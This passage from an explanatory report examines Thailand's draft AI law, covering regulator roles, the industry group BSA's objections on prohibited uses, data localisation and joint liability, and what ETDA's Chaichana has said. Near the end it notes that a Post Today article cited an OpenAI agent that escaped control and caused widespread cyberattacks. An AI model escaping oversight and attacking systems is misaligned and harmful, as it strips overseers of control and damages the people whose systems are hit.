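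The bank's loan software would not clearly count as high-risk, because the list does not mention finance. The ban on large-scale discrimination might cover an extreme case, but ordinary lending errors would fall mostly to the Bank of Thailand.

ETDA's role has become less clear, and the law it is drafting may leave much of the enforcement to others. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the 2025 principles would have created no new regulator, and AIGC would have overseen implementation by doing research, writing guidance, supporting sandboxes and working with other countries. The 2026 draft gives important powers to a national AI committee. Tilleke & Gibbins describe the committee as yet to be formed, whereas Digital Policy Alert reports that the draft would designate an existing one. Rajah & Tann Asia, in *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026), finds that the draft does not clearly name a single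 regulator and expects the authorities for each sector to write their own rules.

### Objections to the draft

The most detailed public objections come from BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. It supports risk-based regulation but wants large parts of the draft removed.

BSA objects that the committee could add new prohibited uses by announcement, without any criteria in the law. This objection seems right, since a company couldn't know in advance what it may sell. BSA would rather drop the prohibited category, or else have a short closed list that the government reviews periodically after consultation. A closed list could leave a new danger legal until the next review, so a middle course would let the committee add uses but require criteria and a public hearing first.

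BSA also objects to letting each sector's regulator start the process of designating high-risk systems, because the same software could then face different rules in a hospital and a power station. It wants one central list of high-risk *uses*, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan, medical care or housing. On this point, the industry's proposal would protect a loan applicant better than the government's draft.

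Another dispute is about where AI services process data. The committee could require services for state agencies and critical infrastructure to process data inside Thailand, and could impose compulsory terms on their suppliers' contracts. BSA answers that security software detects new attacks by comparing data from customers around the world, so keeping Thai data apart would make Thai banks and hospitals easier to attack. This is a good argument for exempting security tools but a weaker one against the whole provision. BSA also has a commercial interest in the matter, since many of its members sell cloud services from abroad.

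The largest disagreement is about who pays for harm. The 2025 principles would have imposed a duty of care on providers of high-risk AI. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, failing to meet the prescribed standards would not automatically have been a violation, but a provider could have been liable if the failure caused harm. The 2026 draft goes further and makes those involved jointly liable whether or not they acted intentionally or negligently. The defences are force majeure, the victim's own conduct and compliance with an official order.

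BSA says this liability arises from violations of the Act. If so, a victim would still have to show that someone broke the law, but not that they were careless. In that case, the companies' main fear is that a supplier that complied would have to pay for a customer's violation it could not control. BSA wants Thailand to delete the clause and rely on existing civil law, or hold each company responsible only for its own faults.

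Victims have difficulty proving fault. A woman wrongly refused by the loan software cannot see the model, the training data or the contract between the bank and its supplier. Joint liability lets her claim from either company and leaves them to divide the cost. A compromise might keep that right but let a supplier that followed the rules recover the money from the bank.

Others doubt that Thailand needs a strict law yet. In Post Today's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026), the commentator Pachara Naripthaphan proposes using existing law for immediate problems and setting standards according to risk. Thailand's data protection, intellectual property and computer crime laws already support some claims for harm, according to Bangkok Post's *Ins and outs of AI governance*. ETDA's senior adviser Sak Segkhoonthod argued in 2025 that Thailand still needs an AI law to manage the technology's effects.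 It is unclear how ETDA has answered BSA's specific points, or what Thai academics and civil society groups told the agency about the 2026 draft.

Both the law and the sandbox were still plans in late 2026. A sandbox lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision before general release, often with some rules relaxed. The draft law provides for sandboxes in regulated sectors, and Post Today reported in November that ETDA was planning a "Governance Sandbox" and still promoting the draft. After ETDA revises the text, the ministry must submit it to the cabinet before the ordinary legislative process begins. In July 2026 Rajah & Tann Asia estimated that the law would take effect in six to 24 months, or between January 2027 and July 2028.

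### What Chaichana has said about AI

Chaichana presents AI governance as a way to make people trust the technology enough to use it. In a June 2026 ETDA release published by RYT9, *ETDA เตรียมจัดงานใหญ่ AI Governance Week 2026*, he described good governance as a foundation of trust that lets innovation grow safely and responsibly, not merely a restriction on it.

The risks he names are mostly ones that Thai institutions already face. Besides citing the altered picture at the school, he told the education consultation that AI use must come with data protection, transparent systems, less algorithmic bias, equal access to technology and protection of children's rights, especially for vulnerable groups. Post Today's July article says ETDA's AI centre prepares for three main risks: malicious use, technical errors and users who don't understand the technology. The article doesn't attribute this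 list to him.

The published accounts of Chaichana's speeches don't report him discussing catastrophic risk or people losing control of AI systems, so his views on both are unknown. Post Today's November article cites an OpenAI agent that escaped control and caused widespread cyberattacks as a reason for AI governance, but the example is the newspaper's, not his.

Chaichana has been clearest about the rules for public agencies, which he said will go "from a voluntary guideline to a mandatory framework" once the government approves ETDA's proposal. For everyone else, he argued in his keynote that no single framework can suit every organisation, industry and country, and compared AI governance to Thai massage, which a therapist has to adapt to each person. This is consistent with either a law that leaves the details to each sector or no general law at all, and he did not say which he prefers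 for private companies.

The published accounts also do not record Chaichana saying who should be held responsible when AI causes harm. The draft that ETDA put out for consultation contained a joint liability clause, which the agency may still change.
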